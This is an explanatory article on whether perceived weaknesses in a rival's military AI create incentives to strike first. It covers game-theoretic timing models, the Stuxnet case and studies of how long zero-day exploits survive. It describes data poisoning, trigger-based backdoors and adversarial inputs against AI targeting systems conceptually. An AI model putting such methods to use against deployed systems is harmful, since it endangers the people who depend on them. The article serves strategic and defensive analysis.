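# Perceived exploitability of rival AI systems and the incentive to strike first

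## How a belief about a rival's AI could create pressure to act first

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyze intelligence, identify targets, plan supplies and defend computer networks. Like other software, these systems have weaknesses that a rival may find. The perceived exploitability of an AI system is the degree to which a rival state believes it could hack, fool or sabotage that system. This belief might push the rival to act early in a dispute, before the owner can repair the weakness, or it might have no such effect. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out arguments that military AI makes nuclear war more likely and arguments that it does not, and concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between them. Much of the relevant research is about ordinary software or nuclear command systems and applies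 to AI only by analogy.

Suppose that two states, A and B, are in a standoff over a strait. B relies on an AI targeting system that combines satellite images, drone video and radar tracks, and sends missile crews the positions of ships it classifies as hostile. A's cyber unit tells its leaders that it can blind this system for about six hours, but that the method may not work after B installs a new version next month. A's leaders had planned to keep negotiating. They now have a first-mover incentive, which is a reason to act now that exists only because waiting would give up an advantage or hand it to the rival. The strength of this incentive depends partly on how the attack works.

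### Ways to attack an AI system

An AI model is the mathematical object that training produces. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" to mean the model together with the sensors, hardware and other software around it. A can target either the model or the wider system.

The most familiar route is to hack the computers around B's AI model. A would need an exploit, a working way to use a flaw in a system to make it do what the attacker wants. The exploit might freeze the server that receives B's radar tracks, leaving the model undamaged but with nothing to work on. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) describes a similar test on ordinary military software, in which US Navy specialists broke into the F-35 fighter's logistics system undetected. Schneider points out that such a hack could ground a fleet that had no manual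 backup.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while B is still building the system. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model behaves wrongly. Suppose B buys labelled photographs from a contractor. If A gains access to the contractor's files and relabels a few thousand photographs of destroyers as cargo ships, the model may learn to let destroyers pass.

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that responds to a trigger known to whoever planted it. A might add pictures to B's training data that show warships with a yellow square on the deck, labelled as ferries. B's model would do well in B's own tests, because none of the test pictures has a yellow square, and would fail only when A's crews painted one on a real deck. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require control over both the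 training data and the later inputs. A therefore cannot start such an attack in the middle of a crisis, because it must have altered the training data long before.

An attacker can make a trained AI system err without breaking into it, by using an adversarial input designed to cause mistakes. NIST's examples include stop signs that vision software classified as speed limit signs. The war in Ukraine has produced a cruder version. In 2023 tires appeared on the wings of Russian bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tires on top, as RFE/RL reported. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* gives the same explanation. Moore's remark explains the purpose of the tires but is not evidence of how many missiles they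 diverted.

How long A can exploit a flaw in B's system depends partly on the kind of flaw. A software maker can often fix an ordinary flaw with a patch. After a workshop of security and machine learning specialists, Musser and colleagues reported that a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal job, or may have no workable fix. But they also found that some flaws are very short-lived, because many organisations keep retraining on new data and an attack built for one version may fail on another. So B's update next month might leave A's method intact or accidentally stop it from working. B's engineers can't be certain of their defences either, because according to NIST these are based on what seems to work in practice and carry no mathematical guarantee.

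### What "moving first" can mean

A could use the exploit only to blind B's system for an evening and move a convoy through the strait without firing. It could also use the exploit to open hostilities, sinking B's missile boats while their crews have no targets. Or A could have broken into B's networks early, perhaps years before the dispute, to secure access. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, observes that intruders often plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant, whereas states generally use bombs and missiles once they have decided to strike.

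A state that expects to lose its chance to exploit a rival's AI may feel strong pressure to take one of these actions and almost none to take another. Breaking into the rival's system early is much less risky than going to war, so evidence that states do it is only weak evidence that they would use armed force.

But early break-ins are also dangerous. A state that finds malware in its nuclear command systems, Acton argues, may be unable to tell quickly whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage, and it now knows that some of its defences have failed. It may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed that Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

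A state strikes preemptively when it believes its rival is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the rival to be stronger or better protected later. Van Evera's *Causes of War* covers the underlying problems in separate chapters, one on first-move advantages and one on the "windows" that open when power shifts. A's leaders have a preventive motive, since they don't think B is about to attack, only that its system will be harder to blind in a month. A software update puts their deadline inside the crisis, whereas preventive wars are usually thought of as responses to years of rearmament or economic growth. Each side is already watching the other for signs of an attack, so leaders could easily come to have both motives at once.

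A confrontation has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, treats this as half of strategic stability between nuclear-armed states, which also requires that neither side has an incentive to expand its arsenal. Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that specialists have never agreed on one definition of strategic stability, but crisis stability is enough to judge A's position. If B has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, then six hours without a targeting system does not take away B's ability to destroy A's cities, and A would need a very good reason to strike first.

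### From a flaw to an attack

Before the cyber unit's report could lead to war, A's leaders would have to believe five things:

1. B's AI system has a flaw that an attacker could exploit.
2. A can reach that flaw.
3. Exploiting it would have a large military effect.
4. The chance will expire.
5. Attacking now is better than continued peace.

If A lacks any of these beliefs, the argument for war fails, although A might still look for a better exploit or use this one without going to war.

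It is easy to believe that almost any AI system has some flaw, but harder to be confident about a particular one. Acton notes that attackers usually cannot learn by testing what a cyber weapon will do to its real target, and that a simulation is only as good as the intelligence used to build it.

Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) argues that in the networks that serve nuclear forces, the targets that are easier to reach tend to matter less. Satellites, aircraft and ground stations supply so much overlapping data that losing a few sensors changes little, and AI can help the network keep working with the rest. An attack on one of the few hubs that process this data could blind a state, but the hubs are hard to get into because an intruder may need physical access to a cable or a way into an encrypted radio link. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attack on a hub is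 to feed it false data, because operators who discover the deception may stop trusting any of the system's output. These are hypotheses drawn from network theory, and no one has tested them in a nuclear crisis.

She also expects deliberate escalation to be more likely when an attacker is more certain that the effects will be widespread and lasting. A's exploit lasts six hours, which makes it a poor basis for a long war. But because the effect is so short, the exploit is also of little use against B's missile boats unless A fires its own missiles almost immediately afterward, which ties its use more closely to the start of fighting.

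The fifth belief is the demanding one. A formal model can help A choose when to spend a perishable exploit, but the best moment to use it need not be a good moment to start a war. Some invented numbers show the difference. Let continued peace be worth 0 to A's leaders, a war in which the exploit works 10, and a war in which it fails −100. If *p* is the probability that it works, attacking beats peace only when

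10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 0,

which requires *p* to be above about 91%. Now suppose the leaders are convinced that B will attack them next year in any case, after the flaw has gone, and that they value that later war at −50. Replace the 0 with −50 and the threshold falls to about 45%. The exploit is exactly as good as it was before. What has changed is the leaders' view of what peace will bring, and a mediocre exploit is now enough.

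Experience with cyber operations suggests that leaders seldom get this far. Schneider reviews studies of large sets of cyber incidents, cyber operations in conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. The studies do not find that cyber operations are associated with more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seem to have reduced tensions. However, the studies cover cyber operations in general, and an exploit against the one system that finds targets for an entire force might offer an attacker more than most of those operations did.

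### Why belief counts for more than fact

A's leaders act on the beliefs in this list whether or not they are true. If the exploit is worthless, they will find out only after the first missiles are launched. Acton makes a parallel argument about the other side. He argues that in a nuclear crisis, a state that fears for its weapons may threaten to use them, disperse them or even fire them, and that the pressure to do so depends on whether the state thinks an attack could disarm it, not on whether the attack would succeed.

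States can easily make this sort of error about cyberattacks because a good one may leave no trace. Acton argues that a state that doubts its ability to notice an attack can reasonably suspect one is under way even when nothing looks wrong, and in a crisis its officers may blame sabotage for a fault caused by old parts or bad design. AI probably adds to the difficulty because a model can err without enemy interference. If B's targeting system misses three ships in a morning, B's commanders may have no quick way to tell whether bad weather or an adversarial input was the cause.

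A rival's false belief is also hard to correct. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses that deterrence works through the adversary's perceptions, and that AI is opaque because even its developers struggle to explain a model's outputs and its owners keep the model and its training data secret. B could try to convince A that its system is sound, but a convincing demonstration might show A how to attack it. Similarly, A cannot prove that it has an exploit without helping B find and fix the vulnerability.

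Horowitz describes a common cycle in which people first overrate a new technology, then distrust it more than it deserves, and only later judge it about right. He is writing about users' trust in their own AI, but the pattern could also apply to tools for attacking AI. An enthusiastic cyber unit may oversell its exploit, and a military may think its AI is more fragile than it is just after an embarrassing failure.

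### Opportunity and fear

The pressure described so far comes from opportunity, since A thinks B's AI is weak and wants to profit while it can. B can also feel pressure to act first out of fear, if it thinks its own AI is weak and wants to use it before A disables it. Nuclear strategists call this "use-'em-or-lose-'em" pressure.

Schneider's capability-vulnerability paradox is the best-known account of where the fear comes from. Digital technology makes armed forces more effective but also easier to cripple. Schneider illustrates this with the radar of the SA-3 anti-aircraft missile. The upgraded digital version follows more targets at longer range, and its advertised kill probability is between 0.72 and 0.99, up from 0.5. But it also connects to a network that an enemy can attack, and its crews, who need less training, may lose the skill to spot a deception and override it. In 2007, Syrian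 air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft flew into the country, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack may have shut them down.

On Schneider's account, both sides in a crisis have a reason to strike first. The less capable state cannot win unless it cripples the other's networks at the start. The more capable state would win easily with its networks running, but if it has come to depend on them to fight well, it is tempted to destroy the weapons that threaten them. Schneider's historical parallel is Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after an American embargo cut off the oil its navy ran on. The parallel shows how dependence can contribute to a decision to go to war, but Japan depended on fuel, and Schneider offers no example of a state that struck first because it feared for its computers.

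*AI-induced strategic instability*, an entry in the AI risk database PromptRiskDB, quotes research that extends the paradox to AI and warns of a "use-them-or-lose-them" dynamic around powerful but vulnerable military systems. The extension is plausible because Schneider, in an academic version of her argument, names centralisation and dependence on data as the trends that could make the information revolution destabilising, and AI can encourage both. A force that has replaced its human analysts with a model also has less to fall back on if the model fails.

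But B can address this fear with less drastic measures than war. Schneider wants armed forces to keep manual procedures and weapons that work off the network, even if performance suffers somewhat, and in 2016 she judged that few if any states had become completely dependent on digital systems. Horowitz doubts that commanders would hand critical nuclear tasks to algorithms with serious known flaws, because militaries want their systems to work. If B can switch to radar operators and paper charts for a day, it has little reason to fire early. The pressure becomes serious only if the AI does an essential job and nothing can replace it in time.

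Opportunity and fear can also reinforce each other. If B suspects that A is about to blind its missile crews, B may fire while the crews still have targets, and A, expecting this, has a reason to strike sooner. A's opportunity depends on a particular flaw in B's AI that B does not know about, since B would try to repair or work around a known flaw. But B may be afraid merely because it suspects that its AI has flaws and that A is good at finding them, even if A has found none.

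## A model of when to use a perishable exploit

A's cyber unit has a method that may stop working in a month. Strategists disagree about how such a deadline affects a state's behaviour, and Smeets's *A matter of time* contrasts two views. Martin Libicki expects a state with a perishable cyberweapon to be slower to attack, because it will save the weapon for when it needs it most. Andrew Krepinevich expects a "use-it-or-lose-it dynamic", in which a state attacks before its advantage disappears. Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) offers a small mathematical model in which either can be right, depending on the exploit and the stakes. Its examples come from ordinary computer systems and, in one case, a trade embargo. The mathematics would be the same for an exploit against an AI system, although the numbers might be very different.

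### Why exploits expire

Smeets calls cyberweapons transitory because their ability to cause harm is temporary, even if the harm itself lasts. The newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old when Smeets wrote, and a government programme exists to keep them reliable. An exploit's owner can't keep it reliable in the same way, because someone else may find the flaw, after which the software's maker writes a patch and the target's staff test and install it. These steps can take a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of published vulnerabilities were still unpatched a month after publication.

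In Smeets's account, a weapon's lifetime depends on the type of flaw, the attacker's access to it, the payload (the code that does the damage), and who the attacker and defender are. Careless users shorten an exploit's life, and Smeets quotes a hacker who said that selling a flaw to the Russian mafia "guarantees it will be dead in no time". *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a state buying an exploit that the seller also offers to others cannot know how discreet they will be, so it has an incentive to use the exploit before they ruin it.

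Some specialists think an exploit can outlast its first use. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the victim must notice the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon and install a patch, and that the attacker can strike again in the meantime. *Cyber Warfare* adds that attackers may produce new versions of a weapon faster than defenders can patch. A would gain little from this delay if B's crews saw their screens go blank and switched to radar operators within minutes.

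### The model step by step

The model describes a leader who has one exploit and faces a new situation in each period, say a year. The stakes, *s*, are what the leader would gain by using the exploit now. The leader knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future ones.

Persistence, *P*, is the probability that the exploit will still work next period if the leader does not use it now. Stealth, *S*, is the same probability if the leader does use it now. The discount rate is *w*, and *w* = 0.9 means that a gain next period is worth 90% of the same gain now.

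The leader picks a threshold *T* and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least *T*. Let *G*(*T*) be the average stakes on those occasions, and *V* the value of owning the exploit. Then

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*.

The first part covers periods in which the leader uses the exploit, gains *G*(*T*) on average and may still have a working exploit afterward. The second part covers periods in which the leader waits. Solving for *V* gives

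*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year. Take *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4. A leader who acts on a 3 or higher will act two times in three and gain an average of 4.5 each time. The numerator is then 3 and the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the exploit is worth 5.77, the most the leader can get. With this exploit, waiting too long loses far more value than acting too readily. Using it on every roll gives 5.47, about 5% less than the best threshold, while holding out for a 6 gives 2.94, about 49% less.

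If persistence falls to 0.1 and stealth to 0.05, the best policy is to use the exploit at any stakes, even on a roll of 1, which makes it worth 3.66. Waiting for a 3 or higher would reduce its value to 3.19, because the exploit will probably stop working before a better roll comes.

The reason is easier to see by comparing the leader's two choices directly. Using the exploit now yields *s* + *wSV*, and waiting yields *wPV*. The leader should therefore use it when

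*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the future value the leader gives up by acting. In the first example it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so a roll of 3 is enough. In the second it is about 0.16, which is below the lowest roll, so any roll is enough.

Timing depends on the gap between persistence and stealth. If both are 0.8, using the exploit does not shorten its life, so the leader should use it on every roll, even though it is worth 12.50, more than three times as much as the perishable one. A state that uses an exploit early may therefore have a very good exploit. The gap may also help explain why, as Smeets describes, states deploy destructive cyberweapons less than espionage tools. Spying can go unnoticed, but a destructive attack usually attracts an investigation.

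Impatience has the same effect as perishability, because *w* appears in the formula only when multiplied by *P* or *S*. A leader who cares little about next year will act as if the exploit were about to expire. Many later games about the timing of attack and defence omit discounting. Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues (2019) added it to one of these games, FlipIt, because its players valued gains in the distant future as much as gains today.

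The best time to use an exploit also depends on how much the stakes vary. A criminal who steals credit card numbers faces roughly constant stakes and should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible. For states, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4, the leader should then wait for a roll of 4 instead of 3. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own weakness by what happens in quiet times, since a rival may be keeping its best exploits for a major crisis.

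### Adding the cost of retaliation

In these examples even a roll of 1 is a gain, so the leader never loses by using the exploit. Axelrod and Iliev say that estimates of gain should take losses into account, but their worked numbers include none. The following extension is not theirs. Suppose that each use of the exploit brings a cost *c*, from retaliation or war. The rule becomes

*s* > *c* + *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*,

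where *V* now comes from the same formula with *G*(*T*) − *c* in place of *G*(*T*). The table gives the lowest roll at which the leader should act, with stealth at half of persistence and *w* = 0.9.

| Persistence | *c* = 0 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | never |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 6 | never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | never |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | never |

When *c*, the cost of using the exploit, is 0, a fall in persistence from 1.0 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 4 to 1 and raises the chance that the leader acts in a given year from a half to certainty. When *c* is 3, the threshold falls only from 5 to 4, and the chance rises from a third to a half. When *c* is 7, which is more than the exploit could ever gain, the leader should let it expire. Perishability shrinks the second term of the rule toward zero, which removes the reason to wait, but it does not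 change *c*, so the gain from attacking must still exceed *c*.

The cost *c* varies greatly among A's possible actions. Blinding B's system for an evening to move a convoy might have a low cost, so an approaching update could easily change A's decision. Sinking B's missile boats could start a war, so the update should matter much less. But *c* is the extra cost of acting compared with not acting, so it becomes small if A's leaders already expect B to attack.

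Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, reach a compatible result with a different model. They criticise Axelrod and Iliev for leaving out losses, such as the damage to relations with Germany after the alleged American hacking of Angela Merkel's phone. In their model, a weapon brings gains while it stays hidden and losses after it is discovered. They prove that if the gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, a state should use the weapon immediately or never. Persistence doesn't affect which of the two is better, because a weapon used on the first day has had no time to expire.

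### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it together. It made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, hid the change from the control room and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 machines.

Axelrod and Iliev argue that Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. They rate its stealth as good, since it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were very high, because delaying Iran would be worth much less once it could build a bomb. All three factors favour early use, and they conclude that the attackers did use Stuxnet as soon as possible.

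The claim about persistence is doubtful. A weapon that needs four flaws is more fragile than one that needs a single flaw, but Axelrod and Iliev also report that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in two web browsers over three years. If each of four flaws had a 5% chance of rediscovery in three years, independently of the others, there would be about a 93% chance that none would be rediscovered in a given year. Flaws can disappear in other ways, and the browser figures may not apply to Windows, but this estimate does not suggest an exploit that is about to expire.

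The worm's history also suggests that the attackers did not rush. The security company Kaspersky found that an earlier worm, Fanny, was using two of Stuxnet's exploits in 2008. According to the magazine CIO, Microsoft patched one of them only in 2010, after Stuxnet was discovered. Symantec, another security company, traced an older version of Stuxnet to November 2007, with signs of development two years earlier, and found no Microsoft exploits in it. The attackers seem to have run a long campaign and changed their tools along the way, and a model of one exploit with a fixed chance of survival does not describe that well.

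The second case is Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, shortly after Stuxnet became public. The malware spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the company's critical systems, which were on isolated networks. Aramco noticed quickly and cleaned up the infection within four days. Such low stealth would normally favor waiting. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the timing to the stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. Mistakes in the malware also suggest that its makers rushed.

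Axelrod and Iliev's model can fit almost any attack date, because they assign no numbers in the Stuxnet or Aramco cases and infer its inputs partly from what the attacker did. Low persistence helps explain Stuxnet, and high stakes explain the attack on Aramco. For routine Chinese espionage, they suggest that China expected its tools either to expire soon or to stay hidden. None of these explanations fit China's decision to stop rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, which gave importers a reason to find other suppliers, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had acted too early.

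Paulson and Griffin do choose numbers, but theirs are no more convincing. For Stuxnet they set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, which would mean that using the worm made it more likely to survive. They reason that Iran must have expected very large gains from the Aramco attack because it attacked immediately. Their Stuxnet result also depends heavily on how much the possible gain changes each period. In their simulations, immediate use is always best when the gain moves up or down by 1 unit, but only about 35% of the time when it moves by 5 units. A proper test would need the estimates an attacker made before acting, which states keep secret.

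### Stakes that change during a crisis

Axelrod and Iliev assume that today's stakes don't help predict tomorrow's. They accept that this is a poor assumption over very short intervals, and a crisis is a short interval. If the standoff over the strait is getting worse, A may hold back even when stakes are high because it expects higher ones next week. If talks are about to succeed, A's best opportunity may be today. Paulson and Griffin raise a more political difficulty, which is that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised government.

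*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) presented an earlier version of the model for resources such as double agents and broken codes. It showed that a fixed threshold is the best rule under simple assumptions but may not be when the situation evolves from one period to the next.

A's problem also differs from the standard model because B will install its update on a known date. The same die can represent this (again as an addition to the published model). Suppose A can use the exploit once, at no cost, in any of the four weeks before the update. In the last week, A should use it on any roll. A week earlier, waiting is worth 3.5 on average, so A should act only on a 4 or higher. In the first two weeks, it should wait for a 5 or 6. The pressure to act is therefore greatest at the end, and a scheduled update could produce a sudden burst of activity after weeks of restraint. If using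 the exploit has a cost of 3, however, A should wait for a 5 or 6 in the first three weeks and still needs at least a 4 in the last.

Axelrod also assumes that a leader's decision to use a resource does not affect the stakes. This assumption is hard to defend when the decision might start a war. If A blinds B's system and B disperses its missiles in response, A's attack may have raised next week's stakes, and A may no longer have a working exploit. A single number for cost captures this only crudely.

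In a long peace, the passage of time can be a reason to use an exploit early. Axelrod notes that if a resource decays with each year instead of each event, its owner may have good reason to use it for peacetime goals, such as influencing how the other side invests in defence. For an exploit against a rival's AI, this would favour spying or quiet interference over saving it for a war that may not come while it still works.

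### When the rival can react

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the target's vigilance affects persistence and stealth, but only the attacker makes decisions. In practice, B can change both. Faster patching lowers persistence and makes A less willing to wait, whereas better monitoring lowers stealth and makes A more careful, because using the exploit once is then more likely to destroy it. If B patches quickly without improving its monitoring, it could therefore be safer in the long run but more tempting to attack now, at least where A expects little retaliation.

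A later model, in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), follows a flaw from first use to repair. Exploitation leaves evidence one period later, the flaw enters a public catalogue after a further delay, and defenders patch from the catalogue. In this model, an exploit's survival after use depends on how quickly defenders learn and respond, whereas Axelrod and Iliev give it a fixed probability.

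In *Disclose or Exploit?*, Chen, Han and colleagues also let two rival countries report a flaw to the software's maker, which protects their own users. They assume that a country that chooses to exploit a flaw should begin as soon as its code is ready, because an attack with a single exploit gains nothing by waiting. That holds if the stakes are constant, but in Axelrod and Iliev's model changing stakes are the reason to wait. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can make sense for attacks that combine several exploits, as Stuxnet did. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* analyzes a related pair of games and finds that at least one state will have an incentive to prepare for attack instead of securing its own systems. This supports the idea that states will stockpile exploits, but it is less informative about when they will use them.

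*A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) is the most direct treatment of striking first and slightly predates Axelrod and Iliev's paper. It models two players searching for the same flaw. A player who finds it can attack at once or spend time building a better weapon. If both know the flaw, both should attack immediately. If only one knows it, that player should wait as long as another period of work adds more to the weapon's value than the player risks by giving the rival time to find the flaw. Suppose the weapon's value grows by 1 each period up to a maximum of 5, and the rival has a 20% chance per period of finding the flaw and making an attack worth 1. Each period of waiting adds 1 and risks an expected loss of 0.2, so the player should wait until the weapon is worth 5 and then attack.

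Schramm and colleagues conclude that deterrence does not exist in this game, because the first attack reveals the flaw and leaves the victim no way to retaliate. They limit this conclusion to a contest over one flaw with no outside consequences. A military, economic or diplomatic response could restore deterrence, as could a large stock of other exploits. They also assume that a player who knows the flaw can tell whether the rival knows it too, which real states rarely can.

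The game fits AI only when both sides are vulnerable to the same flaw. That might be true of two militaries that adapted the same openly available model. If the flaw comes from B's own training data, B would end A's opportunity by discovering it but would not gain a weapon against A.

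## How long software vulnerabilities stay secret

Axelrod and Iliev's model requires a figure for persistence, and A's leaders would need one too. The best-known public evidence comes from two studies published in 2017. Both cover ordinary software, mostly commercial products such as Windows and Chrome, and not flaws that a model acquires in training. They are most relevant to how long A could rely on a way into the computers around B's targeting system.

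### A private collection of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, obtained the data on condition of anonymity, and they call the group BUSBY. They treat the collection as a rough stand-in for a state's arsenal because some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments and governments use many of its products.

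Ablon and Bogart say an exploit "dies" when someone outside the group makes the flaw public. A quarter of the exploits died within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Many were still alive when the study ended, so they fitted a curve to estimate the mean life, which came to 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). They found no feature, such as the platform or the kind of flaw, that distinguished long-lived exploits, although the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

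They also calculated how many exploits others would have found if the stockpile's owner checked it regularly and discarded the dead ones. With yearly checks, others had found 5.76% in the median year. With checks every 90 days, the median was 0.87% per interval. Over the full 14 years, others had found about 40%. All three figures come from the same exploits, so quoting one without its time window can make secrecy look either very safe or hopeless.

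The data have several biases. BUSBY held back another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive, and these may well have been among its best. Software makers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so some exploits that Ablon and Bogart counted as alive may no longer have worked. Their estimate of mean life also leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working on current versions because the maker rewrote the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. This omission is large, since exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that rewriting disables more of their exploits than rediscovery does. On the other hand, the estimate also leaves out 13 "immortal" flaws in products that nobody maintains any more. Armed forces keep equipment for decades, so B's system might well contain a few such flaws.

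People who sell exploits seem to think in shorter periods. One team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted at least 12 months, and that it preferred its flaws to become unusable after 18 months so that it could sell new ones. This describes what buyers will accept, and Ablon and Bogart call it more an emotional benchmark than one based on operational data. But nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders were indeed short-lived. Two stopped working when code was rewritten, and the other seven lasted about 1.4 years on average.

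### Flaws that people report

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. (Bruce Schneier is a security technologist, not the Schneider of the capability-vulnerability paradox.) Of the 2,679 records they gathered of mostly serious flaws in four pieces of software, 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers. The rate was 21.9% for the Android operating system, 14.0% for the Firefox browser, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic.

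These are corrected figures. The version Herr and colleagues published in July 2017 put rediscovery at 15 to 20% a year, a range that Naked Security, a security company's news site, repeated. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. First, many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing software, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues then put Chrome's rate at 6.2%, and a manual check later raised this to 10.8%. The second mistake was the original abstract's suggestion that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier withdrew this, calling it at best a thought experiment, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which flaws they keep.

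Even the corrected rate is more than double RAND's 5.76%, partly because different kinds of people found the flaws in each dataset. Herr and colleagues' data include only flaws that someone willing to report them had already noticed, so all of them are the kind that such people find. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws to keep secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look in different places and use different methods, and some take pride in reading code by hand and never using automatic tools.

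Herr and colleagues could observe a second discovery only between the first report and the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that has already been patched. About 64% of Android's rediscoveries came within a month. Others would have more time to find a flaw that stayed unpatched for years, so the study's rediscovery rates are probably too low for flaws that a state keeps secret.

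OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate is based on only two duplicates among 57 records, and the record-keeping was poor. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, yet the project credited only one of them in its records. Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

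Neither study measured how often two rival states find the same flaw. Even that rate would be an imperfect measure of A's risk, because A loses its exploit when B, or someone who will tell B, finds the flaw. If B's targeting system runs on a commercial operating system, thousands of outsiders are looking for flaws in it. Flaws in software that B's engineers wrote themselves probably last longer, because only those engineers and a few spies are looking. But B would not announce a repair, so A might discover it only when its exploit failed.

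### From lifetimes to persistence

If others find 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, persistence is about 0.94. An exploit with a constant death rate and a mean life of *L* years has a persistence of e^(−1/*L*), which for 6.9 years is about 0.87. Both figures count only flaws that became public, so the gap between them comes from the difference in method and not from other causes of death.

The 0.94 figure is for a whole stockpile in a median year, and some years were much worse. Typically, about 17% of the stock had an uncertain status and another 12% was in rewritten code, so neither group could add to the count of flaws found by others. Most of a standing stockpile is also fairly old, so it has already survived the period when new exploits tend to die.

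The 0.87 comes from tracking 127 exploits individually from their creation. Of these, 26 became public in their first year, so first-year persistence was only 0.79. It was around 0.9 in each of the next three years. A constant rate of disclosure accurately predicts that about half will still be secret after five years, but it overestimates how many will stay secret through the first. If this pattern is real, a new exploit should put more pressure on A's leaders than one their cyber unit has held for three years. Ablon and Bogart are cautious about the pattern because the estimated disclosure rate at each age is too uncertain to show that the risk is especially high in any particular year.

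The table below uses these figures in the die example from Axelrod and Iliev's model, with *w* = 0.9 and stealth equal to half of persistence. It treats Herr and colleagues' rates as if they were yearly.

| Basis of the estimate | Persistence | Lowest roll to act on, no cost | Lowest roll, cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 0.97 | 4 | 5 |
| Ablon and Bogart, whole stockpile | 0.94 | 3 | 5 |
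| Ablon and Bogart, 6.9-year mean life | 0.87 | 3 | 4 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 0.87 | 3 | 4 |
| Ablon and Bogart, first year | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 0.78 | 2 | 4 |
| Ablon and Bogart, bought exploits | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |

A leader who faces no retaliation should act on a 3 whether the right figure is 0.94 or 0.79, so the argument over rediscovery rates matters less for timing than one might expect. On these figures, A's leaders would have little reason to hurry unless they knew something specific, such as the date of B's next update.

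### Losing many exploits at once

A state can also lose its exploits to theft. The Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Herr and colleagues, the leak included five serious vulnerabilities, only one of which other people had previously discovered, so it exposed the other four at once. They warn against reading much into this 20% rediscovery rate, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent or how typical they were.

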